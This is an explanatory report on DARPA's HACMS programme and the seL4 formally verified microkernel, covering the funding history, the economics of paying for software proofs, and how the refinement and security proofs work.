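# DARPA's HACMS programme and the seL4 verified kernel: public funding of formal verification

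## The kernel, the programme and who paid for them

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost program of a computer, and the first general-purpose kernel to come with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification says. Researchers in Sydney finished that proof in 2009. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. It ran from 2012 to 2017 and used seL4 and related tools to make drones, a helicopter and army vehicles hard to hack.

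The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly with or without pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, hired attackers quickly got into the helicopter's computers and took over flight control. Engineers then reworked the software with formal methods, and the attackers failed to break in again when given six weeks to try. They also failed when they started from inside the camera system. Their last attempt took place in flight, with two test pilots aboard.

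### Kernels, specifications and proofs

A kernel is the software that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with full control of the hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that any bug there can do arbitrary damage, because nothing can shield the rest of the machine from it. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code running in this mode. A microkernel contains only the parts that must have full control, while device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 manages memory, threads of execution, messages between programs and access rights in about 10,000 lines of C code. It can also divide a computer into partitions, so that software in one can affect the others only through permitted channels. Little Bird's attackers started from inside such a partition.

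A specification states precisely, in logic, what a system must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. Code has functional correctness if it always behaves as its specification says, and the Sydney team proved this for seL4 in 2009. Their proof was a refinement proof, which showed that the more abstract specification allows everything the C code can do.

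The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The user states a theorem and works out its proof, and the program checks that each step follows the rules of the logic. Isabelle users can type "sorry" where a proof is missing, which lets colleagues build on the unproved claim. seL4's *History*, the project's own chronology, says the team had hundreds of these placeholders and counted them to measure progress. The measure was imperfect because the count rose whenever someone discovered a new property that needed proving. The count reached zero on 29 July 2009.

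A test runs a program on chosen inputs and shows only what happened on those. A function that accepts two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a tester who checked a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. A kernel can be in vastly more states than that. A proof reasons about the code itself and so covers every case at once. This is why formal verification, unlike testing, can show the absence of whole classes of vulnerabilities, as Murray, Matichuk and colleagues write in *seL4*. However, the proof establishes only what the specification states, and it depends on assumptions, such as that the hardware is correct.

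CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, shows both the strength and the limit of such proofs. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and the proof establishes that CompCert's translation preserves the program's meaning. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and by 2011 had found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the hardware model that the proof assumed. About six processor-years of testing found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler he tested had bugs in that part.

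Testing is therefore still useful where there is a proof, because it can catch a false assumption. HACMS gave much of its testing to a red team, specialists hired to attack a system in order to test it. If a red team fails, that shows only that those people found no way in with the time and access they had, and somebody else might find one.

In DARPA's description of the programme, also titled *HACMS*, "high assurance" means functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties. This report uses the term more loosely, for software backed by strong evidence, not always a full proof, that it meets its safety and security requirements. On the HACMS vehicles, some components had proofs of functional correctness, others had proofs of narrower properties, and ordinary Linux, with no proof, ran in its own partition.

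### The organisations

The Trustworthy Systems group at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a public-sector research institute for information technology, designed seL4 and proved it correct. The group worked closely with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Kevin Elphinstone led the design, and Gerwin Klein led the specification and proof. Gernot Heiser headed the wider research group and held a chair at UNSW. He had also co-founded Open Kernel Labs, a company whose engineers kept the researchers informed about what customers wanted. In 2015 CSIRO, the Australian national research agency, absorbed NICTA into its Data61 unit, so "NICTA" and "Data61" in accounts of seL4 usually refer to the same group before and after the merger.

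DARPA set the goals of HACMS and paid the teams. The team for aircraft ran a project with the name SMACCM, which Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts at US$18 million over four and a half years, shared among five partners:

- NICTA supplied the operating-system layer: seL4 and a smaller system, eChronos, for simple processors.
- Galois, an American software company, designed programming languages that rule out common memory errors and used them to rewrite the flight software. It was already an acquaintance, having helped NICTA build a library of facts about machine arithmetic for the original proof.
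- Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, worked on fitting the separate proofs and components together into one argument about the whole vehicle.
- The University of Minnesota shared that work and built the analysis tools for it with Rockwell Collins.
- Boeing contributed Little Bird and the engineers who carried the methods over to it.

A second team, led by the research company HRL, did the same for ground vehicles. Trustworthy Systems, Galois and the University of Minnesota were also on that team, along with several other universities and the US Army's vehicle research centre.

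### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from the chronology by seL4 and from the project log and news pages that Trustworthy Systems kept.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | NICTA starts L4.verified, the project to design and verify a new kernel |
| 29 July 2009 | The team completes the proof of functional correctness |
| August 2012 | HACMS starts, with three phases of 18 months ahead of it |
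| February 2013 | The red team reports control of all the unmodified research vehicles |
| 29 July 2014 | seL4 and its proofs become open source |
| Mid-2015 | CSIRO absorbs NICTA |
| July 2015 | Little Bird flies with seL4 on its mission computer |
| April 2017 | HACMS ends with a demonstration in Sterling, Virginia |
| 7 April 2020 | Six founding members, CSIRO's Data61 and UNSW among them, launch the seL4 Foundation |
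| May 2021 | CSIRO drops the Trustworthy Systems group, which goes back to UNSW |
| 2025 | DARPA turns to programmes that promote adoption of formal methods |

DARPA's account of the first break-in on Little Bird gives no date for it. Fisher and colleagues write that the red team began by attacking every vehicle in the programme for six weeks and demonstrated serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team therefore probably broke into the helicopter in early 2013 too, although Trustworthy Systems' log entry for February 2013 covers only the research platforms, and Little Bird was a commercial one.

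### Who paid for the original proof

When seL4 became open source, some of the press credited DARPA with creating it. A typical headline, from Security Affairs, was *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*. Heiser objected in *Clarification on seL4 media reports* (2014), on his blog microkerneldude, that the kernel was several years older than HACMS and had been a main motivation for it. He traced the mistake to The Register, a technology news site, which corrected its article. HACMS cannot have paid for the kernel's proof, which was complete in July 2009, because the programme started in August 2012. These dates do not rule out other military funding, which has to be checked in the papers and grant reports.

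The funding statement in the long 2014 article by Klein and colleagues lists two funders of NICTA, neither of them a defence body: the Australian government's Department of Broadband, Communications and the Digital Economy, and the Australian Research Council, both through a programme for an "ICT Centre of Excellence". Trustworthy Systems' *Acknowledgements* thanks the developers of Isabelle, Galois, a German verification project that shared some of its technology, Open Kernel Labs, and the NICTA executives who had backed the work from the beginning, which it describes as unusual in a research institution. It lists no outside sponsor. This suggests that NICTA paid for the proof from its general budget, which its managers could commit for five years without a customer for the result. UNSW presumably bore some of the cost too, since researchers on the project also held posts there.

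The lack of any mention of defence in the 2014 article is weaker evidence than it looks. The article's funding statement also omits the US Air Force, which helped pay for some of the later security proofs the article covers. The evidence for that funding is in two reports to AOARD, the Air Force's research office for Asia.

Andronick and Klein report in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* that the earlier grant covered only twelve months at 0.6 of a full-time post. It funded work on a device that connects one user's terminal to several classified networks, one at a time, without letting information leak between them. The design used untrusted Linux for routing and confined the trusted code to the kernel and a manager program of about 1,500 lines. The researchers then proved, on an abstract model of the device, that information could not flow from one network to another.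 They write that they "had previously achieved" the verification of the kernel itself.

The second grant ran from June 2010 to September 2012. In their final report, *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) credit it with partly supporting two further proofs about seL4. One concerned integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data it has no right to change. The other concerned confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot read data it has no right to read, and covered about 98 per cent of the kernel at the time. The integrity proof took less than one person-year, compared with the 25 person-years the report gives for functional correctness. Their report, too, treats the original proof as earlier work.

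The "09" in the earlier grant's number suggests a 2009 award, which may have come near the end of the original proof. But the grant paid for 0.6 of a post for a year, on a different task, so it could have contributed little to a 25-person-year effort. The documents list Australian civilian research money, and no defence money, as funding for the original proof. They are funding statements and grant reports, not audited accounts, so a minor defence contribution remains possible. Military and intelligence bodies did notice the result, and their interest is easy to confuse with sponsorship. iTnews' *Top secret trials for NICTA's kernel breakthrough* describes the intelligence community's interest in using the kernel to keep secret data secure.

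### What the proof meant for DARPA

seL4's influence on DARPA came before DARPA's money, the reverse of the order in the press reports. Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of two verified programs, seL4 and CompCert, was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS because it gave the agency reason to believe the programme had some chance of success. All three authors managed the programme at one time or another, so they are well placed to know. But they were writing five years after it began, when seL4 had become one of its best-known components, and hindsight may have made the kernel's role seem clearer than it was. The claim is still plausible, because Heiser had made much the same one in 2014 and because, as Fisher and colleagues admit, advocates of formal methods had promised software without exploitable bugs for decades and failed to deliver it.

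In 2012 DARPA valued the two programs mainly as evidence that proofs about practical software were possible. Its description of HACMS called for a "clean-slate" approach, in which tools would generate new code from specifications, together with a proof that the code was correct. The first high-assurance quadcopter ran without seL4. The researchers added the kernel in the second phase, when they needed to confine unverified software to its own partition.

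Both seL4 and CompCert came from public research institutes outside the United States. Xavier Leroy built CompCert at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Other governments had thus already taken on the main technical risk of developing the software, and DARPA's US$18 million for the aircraft team paid for building vehicles with it.

American money became more important to seL4 afterwards. Heiser writes in *The seL4 Foundation* that after the group moved to CSIRO in 2015, its research, development and community support continued mostly with money from DARPA and industry. In Trustworthy Systems' *News* (2021), the group put this outside income at millions of dollars a year and named DARPA and the German security company HENSOLDT Cyber among the sources. Ownership of the code had also passed to General Dynamics, an American defence contractor, which released seL4 as open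 source jointly with NICTA in 2014.

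## Why software buyers did not pay for proof

The records of the seL4 proof list no company among its funders, although makers of phones, cars and aircraft all depend on kernels. Economists would expect this for several reasons. A proof costs the same however many people use the code, but all of them benefit from it. Buyers cannot see how secure a program is before they pay. Vendors rarely bear the losses that flaws cause, and time spent on a proof delays sales. Long before seL4, the US Defense Department tried to create a market for verified kernels, and its experience helps to show how much each reason mattered.

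### A fixed cost and a shared benefit

A proof costs the same whether one company uses the code or a thousand do. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described the general pattern in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). The first copy of a software package may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, so competition on price alone pushes revenue towards zero, the cost of one more copy.

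A published proof is also a public good. One vendor's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and nobody can easily keep the next vendor out. Let C be the cost of the proof, n the number of vendors who could use the verified code, and v what it is worth to each of them. The proof is worth having if C is less than nv, their combined gain. No vendor will buy it alone if v is less than C. Both are true when

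v < C < nv.

In an invented example, a proof costs $4.4 million and 20 vendors would each gain $0.5 million from it. Together they would gain $10 million, $5.6 million more than the cost. But a vendor that paid for the whole proof would lose $3.9 million, so none does.

Vendors could form a consortium to share the cost, but each would have a reason to stay out. If all 20 shared the cost equally, each would pay $220,000 and come out $280,000 ahead. A vendor that stayed out while the other 19 went ahead would pay nothing and gain the full $500,000. The other 19 would still pay only about $232,000 each, so its absence would not stop the project. Every vendor can reason this way, but the consortium needs at least nine members, because eight would have to pay $550,000 each for something worth $500,000 to each of them. A contract under which nobody pays until enough have signed would remove the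 risk of paying for a failed project, but vendors would still be tempted to let others sign.

Each member of the consortium would have a reason to understate what the proof is worth to it, in the hope of paying a smaller share of the cost. The members would also have to agree on one specification, and on one version of the code for one processor. If they are rivals and all 20 sell the same verified kernel, none can charge more than the others for it, and much of the gain goes to their customers. That lowers v and makes the consortium harder to form.

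Still, a fixed cost cannot be the whole explanation. A company could keep its verified kernel proprietary and sell it to the same 20 vendors at $300,000 each, for a total of $6 million. Software companies routinely recover large fixed costs this way. If nobody did so with a proof, either there were too few buyers or something held down the price they would pay.

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that a firm captures only part of the value of the basic research it pays for, and so does less of it than would be best for society. Kenneth Arrow, who cited Nelson's paper in 1962 as taking a similar view, put more weight on uncertainty, because a firm cannot insure itself against its research failing. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) makes the same point about large projects.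 An investor may hesitate to risk most of its money on a project that will probably fail, however valuable success would be. The seL4 proof looked like such a project in 2004, when nobody had finished a proof of its kind.

Economists do not all accept the case for subsidy. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections but finds that the empirical evidence still favours the view that markets alone would spend too little on research. Nelson's argument also fits the Sydney team's methods better than it fits a proof about one product. The methods are research in his sense and are useful to people who will never run seL4, while such a proof is closer to ordinary development, which firms usually pay for themselves.

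### What buyers cannot see and vendors do not lose

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market, and Anderson applied the idea to security products. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would offer $2,000. No owner of a good car would sell at that price, so only lemons remain on sale. When buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000. In a later survey of the economics of security, Anderson and Moore found aspects of a lemons market in many kinds of software.

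A vendor with a verified kernel would have to compete with vendors who merely claimed that their kernels were secure. Proof has an advantage over other signs of quality because a sceptical buyer can recheck every step with the proof assistant. But the buyer also needs somebody who can read the specification and judge whether the theorem covers the attacks that matter, and few customers employ such a person.

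Even a buyer who could judge quality might not be the one who suffers from a flaw. Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they used the money more effectively.

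The losses from insecure software often fall on strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computers would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. The liability argument therefore differs from the lemons argument, because even a perfectly informed buyer would underpay for security if other people bore most of the harm.

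Delay adds to the cost of proof. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it and write software for it, and customers who have invested in it find it expensive to switch, so an early lead can decide a market. A vendor that spent several years on a proof might have an excellent kernel but no applications for it. Anderson therefore argued that the attitude he summed up as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was rational. He also thought strict security controls made a platform less attractive by making work harder for the outside developers whose programs draw in customers.

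### Kernels for the Pentagon

The American armed forces had the opposite incentives. They would suffer directly if secrets leaked, and they employed people who could judge a design. In the 1960s they began to share computers among users with different security clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that Bernard Peters, a National Security Agency (NSA) official, estimated in 1967 that a properly designed operating system would probably cost no more than 10 per cent extra.

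In 1972, a panel under the consultant James Anderson reported to the Air Force that its testers had broken into every existing system they had tried. The panel estimated that the resulting inefficiencies cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme. It adopted an idea from Roger Schell, an Air Force major, to put everything that enforces security into a kernel small enough for people to analyse completely.

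If those figures were even roughly right, the Air Force could justify paying for the work alone, since its own v was far above C. It began paying, but Steven Lipner recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The funding ended in 1976. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest another possible motive, that Schell's superiors doubted one service should pay to solve a problem that belonged to the whole department. If so, parts of a single government faced the same difficulty as the 20 vendors.

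ARPA, now DARPA, kept funding the research, and by the late 1970s it was funding or co-funding at least four secure operating systems. One was the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), which Ford Aerospace started in 1978. It offered programs the same services as Unix, and its developers designed it for formal verification and wrote it in Modula, a language that prevents some of the errors possible in C. SoylentNews' *Modula-based source code resurfaces after nearly four decades* (2026) quotes Tom Perrine, who worked on KSOS at the contractor Logicon, as saying that it ran in guard systems, which control what passes from a classified network to a less classified one. The research money produced something that intelligence agencies used, but not a product that other organisations could buy. Lipner points out that the developers of all four systems were government research contractors,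 and that nobody had yet tackled getting their results into commercial computers.

### A rating instead of a grant

Stephen Walker, who had managed ARPA's work on computer security, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and promoted a different strategy. The department would publish criteria for secure systems, manufacturers would build to them at their own expense, and government specialists would evaluate the results. The criteria appeared in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book because of the colour of the cover. The lowest division, D, was for systems with minimal protection. Lipner's table of completed evaluations shows what manufacturers submitted in the higher divisions. Its counts include repeat evaluations of new versions.

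| Class | What distinguished it | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter control of access, with a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces secrecy labels, whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, partly by machine, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

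An A1 proof was much weaker than seL4's. It showed that the design obeyed a mathematical model of secrecy, in which users could not read above their clearance and programs could not copy secrets to places where users with lower clearance might read them. It did not show that the code followed the design. Early drafts had a higher class, A2, for proofs about code, but the final scheme did not include it. On one project of the time, specialists verified between two and six lines of code a day. At that speed, a kernel of 50,000 lines would have taken roughly 33 to 100 person-years. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that fewer than 200 people could do such work.

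Even the weaker proof was hard to sell. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor and the first system with an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5 per cent more customers than B3, and the company gave up formal work. The Orange Book required the same functions of A1 and B3 systems, so the extra money bought mainly assurance. That makes the estimate unusually clear evidence of how much buyers valued proof.

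Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), maker of the popular VAX minicomputers, gave up later and at greater cost. It conceived a VAX security kernel in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Full field testing began only in late 1989. The tests went very well, and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, although they never completed the formal specification. DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990.

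MacKenzie and Pottinger took the reasons from the developers' own accounts. The hardware the team had designed the kernel for was by then slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines. The team had left out Ethernet support to save time, and potential customers complained. The kernel let many users share one machine just as customers were moving to individual workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. DEC planned to address the technical complaints but was not convinced that the market would ever repay the work.

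Lipner, the manager who cancelled the project, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. His 2015 history repeats his judgement, so it is not independent confirmation, but the estimate from Honeywell, a competitor, supports his view.

More widely, development and evaluation took so long that secure products reached the market expensive and out of date. Buyers chose newer, cheaper products, and the low sales raised the price of each copy further. Government buyers did this too. One person whom MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed recalled requests for proposals with strong security requirements that officials later waived or weakened. Blacker, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network, did get an A1 rating in 1991. It had taken seven years, five of them in evaluation, but its developers were building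 it for that network and did not have to find a market afterwards.

The department said it wanted A1 systems but did not reliably buy them, which shows how requiring a product differs from funding research. A research contract covers the cost of the work whether or not anyone buys the result. A manufacturer seeking a rating bears the cost itself and recovers it only if customers keep insisting on the rating when a cheaper product is available.

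The same government had more success with a modest requirement. In 1987 it told agencies handling national security information to use systems rated at least class C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, and agencies soon found it hard to buy one without the rating. Companies could add the features C2 required to products they already sold, so the extra cost was small and customers could not easily avoid paying it.

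A1 also tests the lemons argument. A government rating tells buyers which product is good, so if hidden quality had been the main obstacle, A1 products should have sold once they had their certificates. They did not, which makes a small number of buyers and a low value per buyer more likely causes. But three features of the scheme weaken the test:

- The rating tied assurance to secrecy labels, which banks and most other companies did not want at any price.
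- Export rules, a government policy, shrank the market that the government was trying to create.
- Long evaluations made the certified products obsolete, so buyers never had the choice of a verified kernel that was otherwise as good as its rivals.

The Orange Book scheme's failures continued after it ended. According to Meushaw and Simard's *NetTop Eight Years Later*, an NSA advisory board warned in 1999 that the security of the government's most sensitive systems had declined dramatically over the previous decade, even though the Orange Book's evaluators had encouraged numerous high-assurance platforms. Lipner found that only one of the high-rated products, a descendant of SCOMP, was still on sale in 2014. That year the American evaluation scheme stopped broad examinations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

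### Firms that do pay

Some companies, most clearly chip makers, have paid for formal methods without any grant or government rating. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led the company to take a $475 million charge, much of it for replacements. A manufacturer cannot repair a circuit with a software update, and Intel proved the correctness of arithmetic circuits in later processors. When a single mistake can cost that much, v exceeds C for one firm and the public-good problem disappears.

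Amazon Web Services runs the software behind the computing it rents out, so failures quickly become its own problem. Its engineers adopted model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. Fisher and colleagues report that the engineers had found testing inadequate for catching subtle design errors, and one-in-a-million events happen every second on a service of that size. Even after the model has been checked, the code may differ from it.

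Amazon engineers Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai described more recent practice in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025). Teams still check models of their designs, alongside lighter methods such as generating many random tests from a stated property or simulating failures in a repeatable way. Amazon also proves theorems about a few critical components, including Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. The engineers proved properties of a compact model of Cedar, then tested the production code against that model.

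Facebook chose an even cheaper method, a tool called Infer that examines each change a programmer submits, without running the program, and reports likely errors such as the use of missing data. Infer's theory comes from research on program proof, but a clean report does not guarantee that the code is free of errors. The tool does, however, work on millions of lines of code that change every day, which no team could verify by hand.

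Of these cases, CompCert, the verified compiler, comes closest to a sale of full proof. A German company, AbsInt, licenses it commercially, and Airbus engineers have evaluated it for flight-control software. It was attractive partly because it could produce faster code. Makers of such software had often switched off compiler optimisations because they could not show that these preserved the program's meaning, and CompCert's proof covers its optimisations. But a French public institute had already paid for the basic research, so licence fees did not have to recover the whole cost of the proof.

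Companies will also pay a great deal for certification when a customer insists on it. In *Getting it Right* (2009), a column for embedded systems engineers, Jack Ganssle estimated that Green Hills Software had spent more per line on a high security rating for its kernel than NICTA had spent on the seL4 proof, though the rating was weaker evidence. This suggests that some vendors could have afforded proof. However, Green Hills was paying for something defence customers already recognised, and in 2009 no purchasing rule required a proof of code.

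### Whether full proof was worth its price

Perhaps buyers understood what a full proof offered and judged it too expensive. In the notation of the example, C would then be greater than nv, and there would be no market failure for a government to correct. Nobody would buy under either this explanation or the public-good one, so the lack of sales is not evidence for one over the other.

Ganssle called the cost of the seL4 proof "astronomical" and put it at about twenty times that of writing ordinary firmware. The behaviour of well-informed buyers supports him. Banks had good reason to care about security, but MacKenzie and Pottinger found that banks and other civilian users wanted functions like those of the Orange Book's C classes and did not much mind the low assurance that came with them. These users did not think they faced the same attackers as the armed forces. Amazon and Facebook can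 afford any method, but for most of their code they choose methods that find many errors cheaply rather than a proof that excludes them all.

Cheap methods are weak against a determined attacker, though, as Anderson showed with a calculation. Suppose a large operating system has a million bugs, and each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, and so will probably have missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, which does not follow from his figures.) Removing most of the bugs therefore leaves most of the danger. Much more of it could be removed by eliminating every bug from a small component that controls everything else. A buyer who judges security by the number of bugs fixed would therefore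 undervalue a proof.

Private buyers also leave out harm to other people, though the manufacturer can eventually have to pay for it. Fisher and colleagues report that the maker of Jeep had to recall 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission on a motorway in 2015. Before that recall, anyone estimating v for a verified car component would probably have set it too low.

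For the A1 products, the evidence favours the view that buyers found proof too expensive. Few customers faced the threat that those systems addressed, and Honeywell's own staff could find hardly any who would choose a product for its proof. That conclusion is harder to extend to seL4, which is smaller, does not have the military's secrecy rules built in, and can serve many more kinds of product. SoylentNews wrote in 2026 that very few operating-system kernels had a formal proof, but that does not settle whether buyers value one, because companies have been able to use seL4 free of charge since 2014 and have little reason to pay for another proven kernel. What users have done with seL4 is better evidence of how much they value the proof, although they still have to pay to build a product around it.

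## What was proved about seL4

The proofs about seL4 go down to the machine instructions, whereas the proofs for an A1 rating stopped at a system's design. According to the seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, the seL4 proofs show that the binary code of the Arm and RISC-V versions implements the behaviour in the abstract specification "and nothing more". Further proofs show that this behaviour stops programs from changing or reading data without permission.

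### From the specification to the binary

The proofs link four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. The first, the abstract specification, defines the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the kernel) and of events such as device signals. It specifies the details that programs depend on, such as the binary encoding of each request, but omits how the kernel produces the effects.

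The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The kernel's designers first wrote these as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL. Klein and colleagues note that nobody needs to trust this translation, because the proofs are only about the translated version.

Programmers then wrote the C code by hand, following the Haskell prototype. They could not use the prototype itself as the kernel because Haskell programs rely on a body of supporting code much bigger than seL4, which would have needed its own proof, and because Haskell's automatic memory management makes it unsuitable for systems with strict deadlines. Writing the C by hand also let the programmers make the kernel fast. To reason about this code, the team first had to define in logic what each C construct in it does.

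By 29 July 2009 the team had proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. These proofs covered the version for 32-bit Arm processors and made the large assumption that the compiler, GCC, was correct. Heiser (2026) observes that GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. It may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof.

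In 2013 the team published a proof of the last step, from C to the binary. They kept GCC and checked its output for this one program, rather than proving a whole compiler correct as CompCert's developers had. They showed that the compiled instructions do what the C code does, using a mathematical model of the Arm processor to define what the instructions mean. The model was developed at Cambridge and extensively tested against real chips. Automatic provers did part of this work. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that two of these provers offer less assurance than Isabelle, although it rates the combination of tools highly.

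Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so seL4's programmers wrote a hand-optimised shortcut for the most common kind. The shortcut has no abstract specification of its own. Instead, the team proved that it always has the same effect as the ordinary code for sending a message.

### How a refinement proof works

A refinement proof needs a relation R between the states of two descriptions. Let a be a state of the abstract description and c a state of the concrete one. R(a, c) means that c correctly represents a. The concrete description refines the abstract one if two conditions hold:

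- Every possible starting state of the concrete description represents a permitted starting state of the abstract one.
- If R(a, c) holds and an operation takes the concrete description from c to c′, then the abstract description allows the same operation, with the same answer to the caller, to go from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

In symbols, the second condition is

R(a, c) and c → c′ imply that there is an a′ with a → a′ and R(a′, c′).

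The two descriptions match at the start and still match after each operation, so by induction they match after any number of operations.

Suppose a kernel hands out eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. In the specification, the state is the set F of free slots. The code stores one byte b, with one bit for each slot. The relation R(F, b) holds if, for every i from 0 to 7, slot i is in F exactly when bit i of b is 1. If F = {1, 4, 6}, then b = 2 + 16 + 64 = 82.

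The specification requires "allocate" to return an error and change nothing if F is empty, and otherwise to remove some member i from F and return it to the caller. The code returns an error if b = 0. Otherwise it finds the lowest 1 bit, changes it to 0 and returns its number. With b = 82, it returns slot 1 and leaves b = 80, which represents {4, 6}.

To prove that "allocate" preserves the relation, suppose that R(F, b) holds before the call. There are two cases:

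- If b = 0, no bit is 1, so F is empty. Both descriptions give an error and change nothing, so R still holds.
- If b is not 0, the code picks a slot i whose bit is 1. R puts i in F, so the specification allows this choice. Afterwards bit i is 0 and i is no longer in F. No other bit has changed and no other slot has entered or left F, so R holds again.

This argument covers every value of b at once, and it would also work for a million slots. It shows that the code does only what the specification allows, though the code may do less. For example, the specification would have allowed slot 1, 4 or 6, but the code always takes the lowest.

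A programmer might implement "free slot i" by adding 2^i to b. This works if slot i is in use, but if a program frees slot 1 twice, the second call adds 2 to a byte whose bit 1 is already set, and the sum carries into bit 2. If b was 82, it becomes 84, which represents {2, 4, 6}, so slot 2 now counts as free even though another program is using it. Tests that never free a slot twice would all pass, but the refinement proof would fail at this step. The programmer could fix the code by setting the bit instead of adding, or prove that no part of the kernel ever frees a free slot. That property would be an invariant, meaning that it must hold throughout the kernel's operation.

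Refinement is valuable because it lets people prove properties of the short, abstract specification and apply them to the code. For example, it is easy to see from the specification of "allocate" that it never returns a slot in use, so the bitmap code never does either. The seL4 team states many such properties in the form {P} f {Q}, which means that if P is true before operation f runs, Q is true after it.

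Refinement does not preserve some security properties. The specification lets the code choose any free slot. Code that returned slot 4 when a secret bit was 0 and slot 6 when it was 1 would still refine the specification, yet it would reveal the secret to whoever asked for a slot. To extend a proof of confidentiality to the code, the team needs a specification that leaves no such choice open.

### Bugs that functional correctness rules out

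The two refinement proofs of 2009 rule out several kinds of programming error in the C code they cover. One is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Attackers often use buffer overflows to insert their own instructions. The team proved that every array access in the kernel stays within bounds. They also proved that whenever the kernel uses a pointer, which is a stored memory address, the address is not null and leads to data of the expected type. The proofs also rule out division by zero and errors from arithmetic overflow. No sequence of requests can make the verified code run an attacker's instructions inside the kernel, because the specification includes no such behaviour.

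The seL4 team also proved that every system call finishes, so the kernel cannot hang in the middle of one. They proved this for the specification, and the refinement proof extends the result to the code. A program that sends a malformed request gets an error message.

Tests can run every line of a program and still miss such errors. *Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2010), a shorter article by Klein and colleagues, gives the example of a program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16 run both branches but miss the division by zero when x = −1 and y = 0.

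The functional correctness proof covers only the kernel. A faulty device driver can still stop responding, and an application can delete its own data. According to the 2010 article, the proof does not make seL4 "secure for any purpose", because security must first be defined and depends on the whole system, including its users. No proof can establish that the specification describes the kernel people need. The team could reduce that doubt, but not remove it, by proving that the specification has properties people recognise as desirable.

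### Integrity and confidentiality

Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object, such as a region of memory, and give certain rights over it. A program without a capability for an object cannot have the kernel act on it. The security proofs show that this capability system enforces a policy about which parts of a computer may affect which others. The team published the integrity proof in 2011 and the confidentiality proof in 2013.

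When software in partition p is running and a step takes the machine from state s to state s′, integrity requires every object x to be the same in s′ as in s unless the policy lets p change x. The team proved this together with authority confinement, which means that programs cannot gain or pass on rights beyond those the policy allows. Without authority confinement, a program could stay within its current permissions while acquiring new ones to use later.

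In the confidentiality theorem, s ~ t means that states s and t look the same to partition p, so they differ only in data p may not read. In the simplest case, where the policy lets nothing flow into p, the theorem is that if s ~ t, and the same step takes the machine from s to s′ and from t to t′, then s′ ~ t′. What p sees therefore does not depend on the other partitions' secrets.

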